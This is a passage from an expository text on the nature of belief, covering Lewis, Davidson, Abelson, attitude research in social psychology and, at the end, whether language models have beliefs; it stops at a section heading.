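Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, drew a more radical conclusion from cases like these. He had previously thought that people believe propositions, which he understood as sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the proposition that there is beer in Sydney's fridge is the set of all the worlds in which there is. Lewis now proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a *property* to oneself. If *P* is the set of worlds in which *p* is true, then:

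Sydney believes *p* if and only if she self-ascribes the property of living in one of the worlds in *P*

Believing a proposition can be treated as ascribing a property to oneself, because each proposition corresponds to exactly one property of this kind, that of inhabiting a world where the proposition is true. But people can also ascribe to themselves properties that only some inhabitants of a world have, such as being the one who is spilling the sugar.

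Lewis imagined two gods to show that these extra properties are needed. Both gods know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. No further proposition could help them, since they already know all the true ones. Each fails to ascribe to himself a property that he has, such as living on the tallest mountain.

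One might reply that there is another possible world just like theirs except that the gods have swapped places, and that neither knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis answers that telling a god which world he lives in wouldn't help, because that world would still contain two mountains and he might be on either.

The proposal also handles the case of Heimson, a madman from another of Perry's papers who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, and he was right. If they believed the same proposition, they should both be right or both be wrong, since they live in the same world. Lewis says that they both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it.

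This depends on self-ascription being different from ascribing a property to someone who happens to be oneself, as Perry does when he points at the mirror. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) stresses that Lewis treats self-ascription as a basic notion that can't be analysed further. A critic may fairly complain that this doesn't explain the puzzling part of the supermarket case, which is thinking of someone *as oneself*.

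If Lewis is right, every belief is self-referential, even one about glue, whereas only some are if Perry's argument works but Lewis's doesn't. Self-reference doesn't separate belief from knowledge on either view. The gods' problem is that they don't *know* which god they are, and Lewis deliberately ignores the difference between belief and knowledge. He also extends his account to desire, because a person who wants to be healthy wants a property for herself.

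### Does a believer need the idea of belief?

Perry's shopper has to think of himself, but he doesn't have to think about his beliefs. Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a believer must be able to do that too. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty.
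2. Surprise is more than being startled. It requires the man to notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now.
3. Noticing this means having a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief.
4. This concept includes the idea that a belief can be false, and so requires a grasp of the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be. Davidson thought that creatures could get this only by communicating with each other in a language.
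5. So animals without language have no beliefs, and neither do babies.

Davidson knew that people explain what dogs do by talking about the dogs' beliefs, and he didn't want to ban this. He pointed out that someone who didn't know how a heat-seeking missile worked might explain its movements in the same way, by saying it wanted to hit the plane.

But animals do more than flinch when something unexpected happens. In an experiment that Otto Tinklepaugh published in 1928, a monkey watched him put a piece of banana under a cup. When the monkey wasn't looking, he replaced the banana with lettuce, which monkeys like much less. The monkey lifted the cup, often left the lettuce alone, and looked around for the banana. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen, and added a second doll. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if they saw one doll than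 if they saw two.

Davidson could say that the babies were merely startled, but this is harder to say about the monkey, which seems to have gone on looking for something it took to be there. The simplest explanation is that it had represented a banana under the cup and found there wasn't one. It could notice this mismatch by comparing the banana it expected with the lettuce it found, without thinking "I believed there was a banana". If so, the argument fails at the second step. Davidson might insist that a creature that can't think of its own state as mistaken can't be mistaken. But if the truth standard for belief comes from a function, as with Dretske's bacteria, creatures can make mistakes without having the idea of a mistake.

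Small children who can already talk are an even more awkward case for Davidson. In a 1988 study, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet packet and asked what was in it. The children said sweets, then opened it and found pencils. When asked what they had thought was inside before opening it, many three-year-olds said pencils, while most five-year-olds gave the right answer. The three-year-olds had almost certainly believed there were sweets in the packet, since they had just said so, but many apparently couldn't recognise this as a belief they had held. They may have misunderstood the question, and some experiments suggest that much younger children have a simple grasp of false belief. Unless something like this is true, Davidson would have to say that many three-year-olds who can talk believe nothing.

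Most current theories of belief don't require a believer to have the concept of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that an animal or a baby could have the right dispositions, or could store representations in an inner code without speaking a natural language. Connors and Halligan also allow that people may form some beliefs before they learn to talk, so they probably didn't have Davidson's requirement in mind.

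Adults can usually recognise their own beliefs, though a man who believes his husband is cheating but can't admit it is an exception. Even if belief always required this ability, the requirement wouldn't separate belief from knowledge if knowing involves believing, because knowledge would require it too.

### Beliefs as possessions

People also identify with some of their beliefs. In *Beliefs Are Like Possessions*, the psychologist Robert Abelson (1986) proposes that people often treat beliefs like things they own. He notes that English speakers talk of *holding*, *inheriting*, *cherishing* and *abandoning* beliefs. He admits that the comparison has limits, since people rarely talk of selling or stealing a belief.

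Abelson was mainly interested in what he called *distal* beliefs, which people can't easily test. Someone can test her belief that a restaurant is excellent by eating there, but if she believes that oil companies exploit their customers, she will probably never test that belief or do much about it. Abelson suggested that such beliefs have other kinds of value, such as comforting the believer, connecting her with people she admires, or showing what sort of person she is.

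Not every opinion someone expresses is her own in this sense. In some experiments from the 1970s, people who had just changed their minds reported that they had always held their new opinion. Abelson concluded that they had only *borrowed* the old one. He thought people come to own a belief by committing to it in public, suffering for it, explaining it or defending it against attack.

Some of Abelson's evidence came from a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants read a man's life story and learned that he had later joined the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Some had to explain in writing why he might have joined. They then learned that the researchers had made up the Peace Corps detail. Those who had written an explanation were still more inclined than the others to predict that he would join. Ross and colleagues thought that the explanation had given participants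 reasons that survived the correction. Abelson thought that explaining a belief also implies that it is yours. Ross and colleagues' simpler account seems better here, because it is hard to see why anyone would feel attached to a belief about a stranger's career.

Abelson suggested an experiment that might isolate the effect of ownership, but he had no results to report. Researchers would ask some people for their opinion on a topic and others what their opinion *used to be*. People without firm views would make something up in either case, but those in the second group would come to see their opinion as an old one. If ownership matters, they should defend it more stubbornly than the first group.

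### Defending a belief about who one is

Abelson also predicted that a belief becomes more valuable to people when someone threatens it. Mandelbaum's "Troubles with Bayesianism" (2019) develops a related idea, that a *psychological immune system* protects the beliefs people identify with. Evidence against such a belief causes discomfort, which people reduce by finding fault with the evidence, looking for excuses, or even strengthening the belief. *Bayesianism* is the rival view that people adjust their credences roughly in line with probability theory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, both views could be partly right if people handle threats to their self-image differently from other evidence.

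Mandelbaum's most striking evidence is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Teenage girls at a church youth programme read an invented news report that scholars had exposed the New Testament as a fraud. The girls who believed that Jesus was the son of God and accepted the report as genuine became more convinced of his divinity. This is very hard to explain as a sensible response to evidence, but only a few girls accepted the report.

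In a better-known study from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides reported that their views had become more extreme, but the researchers relied on these reports rather than comparing attitudes measured before and after. In another survey that Abelson cites, most strong supporters said that deterrence was their fundamental reason, yet over 90% said they would still support the death penalty if it deterred nobody. The deterrence argument might have been a rationalisation, though some supporters may also have thought that murderers deserve to die.

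Larger and more recent studies have mostly failed to find that contrary evidence strengthens people's existing beliefs. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) corrected false political claims on 52 topics, with more than 10,000 participants, and hardly ever found that a correction backfired. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On average, people moved somewhat towards the evidence, even when it went against their existing views.

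A famous case study is also in dispute. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and colleagues described a small group who expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, many members became more committed and began to look for converts. In 2025, Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher with the film example) used newly opened archives to argue that the group soon fell apart and its leader recanted.

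These results count against the idea that threatened beliefs generally get stronger, but people may still give up beliefs central to their identity more slowly than other beliefs. In 2016, Jonas Kaplan and colleagues challenged 40 American liberals on political and non-political beliefs, and the participants' political beliefs changed less. But this may be because the participants knew more about the political topics or had heard the counterarguments before.

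A more direct test is to make people feel secure about themselves first, which should reduce their need to defend their beliefs. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele found that people who had written about a value important to them judged evidence against their political views more fairly. But in 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues reported a series of studies by separate teams in which similar exercises had little effect on political attitudes and factual beliefs. A short writing exercise may be too weak to reveal any protection that identity gives beliefs, but so far the evidence for a special defence system is weaker than its fame suggests.

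Treating beliefs as part of oneself is probably closest to what people mean by "my beliefs", and it fits the emphasis on core values in Pechey's survey. But Sydney wouldn't feel diminished to learn that the beer was gone, and people can be just as attached to what they know. A whistleblower who has seen her company's secret accounts, and knows that her accusation is true, may make it in public, lose her job over it and spend years defending it. She meets most of Abelson's conditions for owning a belief.

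## Belief and attitude in social psychology

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty may disagree about a matter of fact, such as whether it deters murder. They also have opposite evaluative attitudes towards it, which social psychologists call attitudes. In 1993, the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken defined an attitude as a psychological tendency that people express by evaluating something "with some degree of favor or disfavor". A person who likes beer has this tendency even when asleep, and expresses it by ordering a beer or calling it delicious.

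Other definitions differ mainly in how they describe the tendency. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, treats it as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, review several definitions and find that evaluation is central to all of them. They add that the evaluation can be neutral or mixed, and that people can evaluate almost anything.

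Social psychologists usually distinguish beliefs from attitudes as Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen did in a 1975 book. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) follow them in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, defining a belief as a probability judgement that links a thing to an attribute or an outcome. They distinguish beliefs that something exists ("God exists"), beliefs about what it is like ("magnolias are white") and beliefs about what it leads to ("vaccines save lives"). An evaluative attitude is a judgement of how good or bad the thing is. Sydney has a belief if she thinks that cycling to work saves money, and an evaluative attitude if she is in favour of cycling to work.

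This definition of belief is broader than the everyday one. If Sydney thinks there is a 10% chance of rain, she has a "belief" in rain with a strength of 0.1, although most people would say she believes it won't rain. Social psychologists therefore measure something closer to credence than to taking a claim to be true.

### Is a belief part of an attitude?

Many social psychologists used to include beliefs in attitudes. David Krech and Richard Crutchfield in 1948, and Daniel Katz and Ezra Stotland in 1959, described an attitude as having three components: feelings about the object, thoughts about it, and tendencies to act towards it. The three-part model and Fishbein and Ajzen's scheme therefore classify the same answers differently:

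| Sydney's answer | Three-part model | Fishbein and Ajzen |
|---|---|---|
| "I like cycling to work." | The feeling component of her attitude | Her attitude |
| "Cycling to work saves money." | The thinking component of her attitude | A belief, which helps to produce her attitude |
| "I'm going to cycle tomorrow." | The action component of her attitude | An intention, which results partly from her attitude |

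The three-part model groups Sydney's responses by what they are about, so everything she thinks, feels and intends about cycling belongs to one attitude. Fishbein and Ajzen group responses by kind, so her beliefs about cycling are separate from her attitude towards it. Suppose Sydney adds up her repair bills and finds that cycling doesn't save money, but she likes it as much as ever. Part of her attitude has changed under the three-part model, whereas under Fishbein and Ajzen's scheme she has lost a belief and her attitude is the same.

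In 1984, Steven Breckler tested whether the three components are distinct by measuring how 138 people felt, thought and acted towards snakes, with a live snake in the room. The components correlated at 0.38 to 0.71, so they were related but far from identical. Breckler took this as support for the three-part model. But we would expect similar correlations if people's thoughts about snakes caused their evaluations of snakes rather than being part of those evaluations.

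Wyer and Albarracín doubt that anyone can fully resolve the controversy, but they keep beliefs and evaluative attitudes apart. This distinction lets researchers investigate how one affects the other, whereas some of the connection between them would be true by definition if attitudes were defined to include beliefs.

### Calculating an attitude from beliefs

Fishbein proposed a formula for how beliefs produce an evaluative attitude:

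A = Σ b<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>

Here b<sub>i</sub> is how strongly a person believes that the object has an attribute, or that a behaviour has a consequence, and e<sub>i</sub> is how good or bad she considers that attribute or consequence. Psychologists call this an *expectancy-value* formula, which multiplies the two values for each belief and adds up the results.

Suppose Sydney and her flatmate are both 90% sure that cycling to work would save them money, and both think there is a 40% chance that it would eventually injure them. They rate consequences from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), and both rate injury −3. Sydney is short of money and rates saving money +2, while her better-paid flatmate rates it +1.

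- Sydney: (0.9 × 2) + (0.4 × −3) = 1.8 − 1.2 = **+0.6**
- Her flatmate: (0.9 × 1) + (0.4 × −3) = 0.9 − 1.2 = **−0.3**

They have the same beliefs about cycling, but Sydney is in favour of it and her flatmate is against it. Under the formula, convincing the flatmate that cycling is certain to save money wouldn't be enough to change her mind, since her total would still be −0.2. Showing her a quieter route that halves the risk of injury might change it, since that would bring her total to +0.3. Because b and e can vary independently, someone could in principle have plenty of beliefs about cycling and no evaluative attitude towards it.

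One objection is that the result can depend on how researchers number their scales. Suppose a colleague shares Sydney's values but sees only a 50% chance of saving money and a 10% chance of injury. His total is 1.0 − 0.3, or +0.7, so he is slightly more favourable than Sydney. If the scale had run from 0 to 6 instead, both would have given saving money a 5 and injury a 0. Sydney's total would then be 4.5 and her colleague's 2.5, making her the more favourable of the two. Defenders can reply that the first scale is the right one, because its zero means that someone doesn't care either way.

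That reply doesn't settle how to score beliefs. Some researchers have scored them from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). Sydney is sure that cycling to work won't give her malaria, which would be very bad, so the formula would multiply −3 by −3 and count this as 9 points in favour of cycling. With probabilities from 0 to 1, it would count for nothing, which is more sensible. (Ajzen and Fishbein would also say that only beliefs that readily come to mind affect an attitude, and malaria presumably doesn't come to mind.)

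Another objection is that people may average their beliefs rather than add them up. In a 1965 experiment by Norman Anderson, people formed a better impression of someone with two excellent qualities than of someone with two excellent qualities and two fairly good ones. If people were adding, the two fairly good qualities should have improved the impression, whereas averaging could explain why they made it worse. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín point out that people may also not combine their beliefs at all and instead act on a single one, as Sydney might if she is late for work and thinks only about which way is fastest.

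Evaluative attitudes also depend on feelings, including some that have nothing to do with the object. Wyer and Albarracín describe research in which people mistake their current mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Feelings can also change beliefs. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who had read about the benefits of nuclear power tended to judge its risks lower, although the text didn't mention the risks. If liking cycling makes Sydney underestimate the danger, her ratings could fit the formula very well even though her beliefs didn't produce her attitude.

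### Judgements that look like both

The statement "Birds are cute" links birds to an attribute, as a belief does, but it is also a positive evaluation of them. The psychologists Roland Imhoff and Aileen Oeberst raised this problem by asking why "Japanese cars are good" couldn't be a descriptive belief. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) reply in *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences* that it is an attitude because it places the cars on a scale from positive to negative.

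This reply applies their definition but gives little reason to accept it. Their own examples of descriptive beliefs include "Australians are brave" and "the vaccine is safe", which are both favourable. In their account of how people decide what to do, someone also reasons that vaccines are good if they save lives, that they do save lives, and that they are therefore good. She can then use this conclusion as a premise in deciding to get vaccinated, and serving as such a premise is a large part of what a belief is for.

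It seems better to say that such sentences can express a belief with an evaluation as its content, an evaluative attitude, or both. A person can have either one without the other. Sydney may believe on good authority that a novel is excellent and still find it unbearable. A vegetarian may believe that eating bacon is wrong and love the smell of it. "Birds are cute" is a harder case because it is hard to imagine someone finding birds cute without being at least a little charmed by them.

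Wyer and Albarracín show that the wording of a statement often doesn't settle whether agreeing with it expresses a belief, an opinion or an attitude. Researchers tend to count agreement with "Cigarette smoking is unhealthy" as a belief and agreement with "Cigarette smoking is detestable" as an opinion, although both link smoking to something bad. They also tend to count "Most Americans detest cigarette smoking" as a belief and "I detest cigarette smoking" as an attitude. But a person could agree with any of these statements because she thinks it is probably true. In the last case, her answer expresses a belief about her own attitude, and that belief could be wrong.

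A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that sentences like "Lying is wrong" only express disapproval and are neither true nor false. If he was right, nobody can believe that lying is wrong in the sense of taking it to be true. Peter Geach objected in 1965 that people also say things like "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." Somebody can say this without disapproving of lying, and if she then learns that lying is wrong, she can conclude that getting her little brother to lie is wrong. This inference is easy to explain if "lying is wrong" can be true. Ayer's successors have offered other explanations, but these have been difficult to develop.

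Most people seem to treat at least some moral claims as true or false. In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants whether one person must be mistaken when two people disagree about a claim. Participants treated ethical claims as almost as objective as factual ones, and as more objective than claims about taste or social convention. But they largely treated claims about abortion and assisted dying as matters of opinion.

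### Moral conviction

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies *moral conviction*, the sense that one's position on an issue reflects fundamental right and wrong. She distinguishes it from other aspects of an attitude's strength, such as how extreme, important or certain the attitude is. Two people might oppose a new airport equally strongly, one because of the noise over her house and the other because she thinks building it would wrong future generations. Only the second has a moral conviction about it. In Skitka's account, people experience moral convictions almost as facts about the world that hold for everyone, but these convictions also motivate them and stir their emotions.

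In 2009, Daniel Wisneski, Brad Lytle and Skitka surveyed a nationally representative sample of 727 Americans about physician-assisted suicide. The stronger people's moral convictions on the issue were, the less they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision about it. People who were more religious trusted the Court more, so religion alone doesn't explain the distrust. This fits the idea that people with a moral conviction think there is a right answer that even the highest court could get wrong.

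The survey doesn't show that moral convictions are beliefs, though. People who simply hated the idea of losing might also distrust the Court, and the survey had no question about whether respondents thought anyone who disagreed must be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley's finding about assisted dying suggests that many people don't think the issue has a true answer, although those with strong convictions may well be exceptions. For now, a moral conviction is best described as an evaluative attitude that often comes with a belief that something is right or wrong.

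### "Think", "feel" and "agree" in questionnaires

Skitka often measures moral conviction by asking how far people's *feelings* about an issue reflect their "core moral *beliefs* and *convictions*". Respondents probably understand the question well enough, but it doesn't help anyone tell feelings from beliefs.

The emotion questionnaires that *Emotion beliefs* reviews have the same problem. The Evaluations of Emotions scale is meant to measure beliefs, but its instructions tell people to choose the answer that "best describes what you think" and then call the answers "your feelings" about the statements. On the Emotion and Regulation Beliefs Scales, people report how far they *agree*. On the Individual Beliefs About Emotions Scale, they choose the option closest to their *beliefs*.

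*Emotion beliefs* proposes counting all of these answers as beliefs if the person endorses a statement about emotion as true or likely true. That is reasonable when someone says "I feel that anger passes quickly", because "feel" here means "think". The review excludes statements such as "I like being scared", which it classes as attitudes. But it counts "anger is useful" as a belief, even though someone might agree with that mainly because she enjoys arguing.

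Other researchers use these terms differently. Dickens, Schoultz and Hallett (2022), in *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*, follow a version of the three-part model in which "I think that…" introduces the thinking part of an attitude and "I feel that…" the emotional part. They use "belief" only for agreeing or disagreeing that a proposition is factually correct. Under this scheme, a nurse who says "I think that restraining patients is harmful" could be reporting part of an attitude, a belief, or both.

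The answers Pechey's students gave about global warming showed that people don't treat the words as interchangeable on every topic. A questionnaire that switches between them may therefore record differences in wording as differences in belief. Researchers could avoid some of this by asking separately how likely it is that anger helps people to get what they want and how good or bad that would be, as the expectancy-value formula requires.

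### Implicit attitudes

Questionnaires can only measure what people are able and willing to report. Since the 1990s, psychologists have also tried to measure *implicit attitudes*, which are evaluations that come to mind automatically and sometimes conflict with the person's stated views. In the best-known method, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can using two keys. If someone is faster when pictures of insects share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers infer a negative implicit attitude towards insects. Tormala and Rucker note a dispute over whether people lack access to such attitudes or just don't want to report them.

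The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2008 that many automatic reactions come from *aliefs*, which are clusters of associated images, feelings and impulses. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they knew it was fudge. Gendler would say that the shape set off disgust and an urge to keep away, without anyone believing that the fudge was dirty.

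Mandelbaum thinks that implicit attitudes are beliefs, though ones that a person may be unaware of or reject. His argument is based on how they change. A mere association between two things should weaken only if a person repeatedly meets one without the other, or meets it together with something that has the opposite effect. Reasons and arguments shouldn't affect it directly. So if a single good reason can change an implicit attitude, the attitude is probably more than an association. In 2015, Neil Levy placed implicit attitudes between associations and beliefs, calling them "patchy endorsements". In his view, they have contents that could be true or false, but they respond to too few reasons to count as beliefs.

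Experiments by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) bear on this:

1. Participants read about a man called Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' houses, caused damage and carried off precious things. Both their stated and their implicit evaluations of him became negative.
2. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children.
3. Their implicit evaluations became positive, and were still positive three days later.
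4. Learning about a good deed that had nothing to do with the break-ins didn't have the same effect. The reversal also failed when participants were too distracted to think the new information through.

A single fact reversed the evaluation because it changed the meaning of what participants already knew, as one would expect of a belief. Defenders of the associative account can reply that participants first consciously concluded that Francis was a hero, and that this conclusion then created new associations. The effect of distraction is also consistent with this reply.

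Other results are less favourable to Mandelbaum. In 2006, Aiden Gregg and colleagues gave people an implicit preference for one of two imaginary groups by asking them to suppose that its members were good and the others bad, a surprisingly quick way for an association to form. But when participants were asked to suppose that the groups had swapped characters, their stated preferences reversed while their implicit ones hardly changed. Real prejudices also seem to persist. In two studies from 2016 with 6,321 participants in all, Calvin Lai and colleagues tried nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences. All nine worked immediately, but none of the effects lasted more than a few days.

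A state can resist evidence and still be a belief, as delusions and political convictions illustrate. But implicit attitudes seem to respond to reasons in some experiments and not to equally good ones in others, which is closest to what Levy's view predicts. Implicit attitudes may also include more than one kind of state. The disgust at the fudge looks like an association, whereas the evaluation of Francis West looks more like a belief that he is a bad man.

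### How beliefs lead to behaviour

In 2025 social psychologists debated how much beliefs affect what people do. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between belief and behaviour across many studies, so differences in belief account for about 3% of the differences in behaviour. Beliefs about outcomes correlated more strongly with behaviour, averaging 0.30, while beliefs that something exists and beliefs about what it is like both averaged 0.12.

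Lee and Albarracín argue that a belief affects behaviour only if the person has connected the two by reasoning. People are more likely to make this connection when they are deciding what to do and when the reasoning is short. Someone who believes that a vaccine has severe side effects needs only to conclude that it is harmful and that she won't take it. Someone who believes that drug companies invented the pandemic must conclude that the disease isn't dangerous, then that the vaccine is unnecessary, and finally that she won't take it. She might stop reasoning at any of these steps.

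In a commentary, Tormala and Rucker stressed evaluative attitudes, which they consider closer to behaviour than beliefs are. Two people may both believe that a flat is quiet, but the one who wants peace will like it and the one who wants nightlife won't. Researchers who measure only the belief can't tell which of them will buy it.

Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *From beliefs to behavior*, agree but reply that their model already included evaluation as a step between the belief and the intention. They add that a person's evaluation depends on what she is trying to do. Someone who loves nightlife might reject the quiet flat as a home but rent it for a restful week. This is a good reason not to treat the values in the expectancy-value formula as fixed. Measuring evaluative attitudes is just as useful, though, because researchers still need to know how she evaluates the flat for the purpose in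 question.

Lee and Albarracín also say that evaluations have no effect unless a person has a goal to act. This may be right about overt actions, but evaluations can affect the mind without such a goal. Tormala and Rucker describe a study by John Bargh and colleagues in which words such as "strawberries" or "bombs" flashed very briefly before an adjective. People judged the adjective as good or bad more quickly when it matched their evaluation of the flashed word. Later experiments found the effect even when people only had to read the adjective aloud.

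Evaluative attitudes don't always predict behaviour well either. In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The study is famous as evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour, but LaPiere asked the owners what they would do, not how they felt about Chinese people, so their answers were closer to predictions or statements of policy. He also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the owners had met a particular well-dressed couple travelling with a white professor. Tormala and Rucker make the general point in their commentary that a measure predicts behaviour better when it concerns the same action in the same circumstances.

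A second commentary, by Clayton Critcher and Jeff Galak, warned against concluding from a small correlation that beliefs have little influence. A decision usually depends on several beliefs, so any one of them may explain only a little of it. Lee and Albarracín accept this and say the useful question is which beliefs affect behaviour, and when. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New study explains when some conspiracy beliefs can lead to action* describes research with 6,082 American adults in which conspiracy beliefs mattered more for behaviour when people considered them useful for deciding what to do. However, people may call a belief useful because they have already decided to act on it.

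Both sides accept that an evaluative attitude can outlast the belief that produced it. Suppose Sydney hears that a restaurant has rats and comes to dislike it. Later she learns that the rats were in the restaurant next door. She no longer believes the first restaurant ever had rats, but she may still dislike it and eat somewhere else.

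## Which distinctions matter for an artificial system

Suppose Sydney asks an AI assistant to plan her trip to Bern. The assistant runs on a *language model*, a program that takes some text, the *prompt*, and calculates how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, models work with *tokens*, which can be shorter than words.) It picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict a huge collection of text by adjusting its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They then train it further to give good answers.

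The sentence "The clock museum is closed on Mondays" can be in this assistant in four places:

| Place | How the sentence got there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The training text included many web pages about the museum. | Until developers change the weights |
| The prompt | Sydney typed it. | Until the conversation ends |
| A retrieved note | The assistant searched Sydney's files and copied an old travel note into the prompt. | The file stays, but the assistant has to find it again. |
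| A role | Sydney wants to practise her German, so she told the assistant to play a receptionist who turns visitors away on Mondays. | Until the role-play ends |

Training has made the model likely to produce the sentence when the question comes up, without storing it in the weights as a line of text. A standing belief works in roughly the same way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's standing attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while processing a text.

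In all four cases, the assistant may tell Sydney that the museum is closed on Mondays, so its answer alone doesn't show what it believes, if it believes anything.

### Which theories allow artificial believers

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature held that thermostats and chess computers were real believers only on strongly dispositionalist views. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to attribute beliefs to programs in *Are Beliefs an Epi-phenomenon?* (1972). He pointed out that we state a believer's beliefs in our own language, so we can say that a dog believes its master is holding the ball behind his back without implying that the dog has a language. He thought the usefulness of describing a system this way was an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also treats belief as a way of predicting what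 a model will do, and grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models believe anything.

Suppose the assistant schedules the museum for Sunday, gives the same answer in French, and changes the plan when it finds new opening hours. A dispositionalist who cares only about outward behaviour would need little more evidence to say that the assistant has a belief about when the museum is open. One who also counts felt surprise would want to know whether the assistant feels anything.

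Representationalists hold that belief requires an inner state with the right content. Chalmers explains that theories of content mostly appeal to *information* (what a state correlates with) or *use* (what the state goes on to affect). Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several such theories, and they treat dispositions to act as a separate test. Sceptics can accept some of this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's words could have meaning because its inner states map onto the world, even if the model has no mental states.

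Content isn't enough for belief anyway. A state with the content that the museum is closed on Mondays could be a supposition, or the goal of a campaign to give the staff a day off. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to build *thought logs*, which would record a system's attitudes as well as their contents. For Sydney's trip, part of the log might look like this:

- Judgement (credence 0.9): the museum is closed on Mondays.
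- Goal: Sydney sees the museum.
- Action: put the museum on Sunday's list.

Chalmers says that no broad and reliable method for this exists yet. He also suggests avoiding the dispute over machine minds by defining *generalized* attitudes that don't require a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him explaining that a quasi-belief is just what interpretivists call a belief, and that he is offering a new term rather than a theory. *Interpretivists* hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour says it believes. The new term is useful for researchers who only want to predict what a model will do, but it leaves open whether a false quasi-belief is a mistake, as a false belief is.

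### Trained on text, not on truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give an argument that some language models have no beliefs even if their inner states represent the world:

1. A belief is defective if it is false.
2. Whether a model's inner state is defective depends on what it is supposed to do.
3. The first stage of training, *pre-training*, shapes these states only to help predict the training text.
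4. So a false state that helps to predict the text isn't defective.
5. So none of a purely pre-trained model's states are beliefs.

Suppose the museum started opening on Mondays last year, but most of the web pages in the training text are older. A state that represents the museum as closed on Mondays is now false, and a person in that state would be mistaken. But the state still serves its function in the model, because it is the right one for predicting those pages.

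In this argument, the truth standard depends on a system's function, as with Dretske's bacteria. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer a similar argument, that models can't have beliefs because they only predict sequences. They say this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still came to track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful.

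Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model might represent the world truly because this helps it predict text, but they reply that truth would then be only a means. However, a part can have its own function inside a system with a different goal. Pumping blood is only a means to survival and reproduction, yet a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Similarly, if some part of a pre-trained model helps predict text by keeping track of how things are, its function may be to track the truth, but not if it only keeps track of what people write. Which of these is correct depends on what the model has learned, and a description of its training isn't enough to determine that.

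Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that have only had pre-training. They describe three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as a standard:

- **Further training.** In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, they shape the model's states partly to produce true answers.
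- **Perception.** A camera could make the states responsive to what is in front of it.
- **Selected text.** Developers could choose the training text *because* it is true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe is true. A rater who wrongly thinks that the museum opens on Mondays will give the correct answer a low score. This may not matter much, since children also learn from the approval of fallible adults. Developers now also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, which ties the reward more closely to truth, but only in those subjects.

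Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thought that human feedback made less difference, because a model trained this way still predicts likely words, only now ones that raters would approve of. His example is a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A raw model could complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, whereas a model whose raters prefer neutrality might write "well-known politician". The example separates approval from truth well, but it concerns an opinion. The two are harder to separate when raters can check the answer, as they can with the museum's opening hours.

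It is also hard to test whether a model meets the truth standard. If it gives contradictory answers about whether a museum is open on Mondays, it may have inconsistent beliefs, or it may be faithfully reproducing web pages that contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues say that people don't have this conflict, because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

### Being able to go and look

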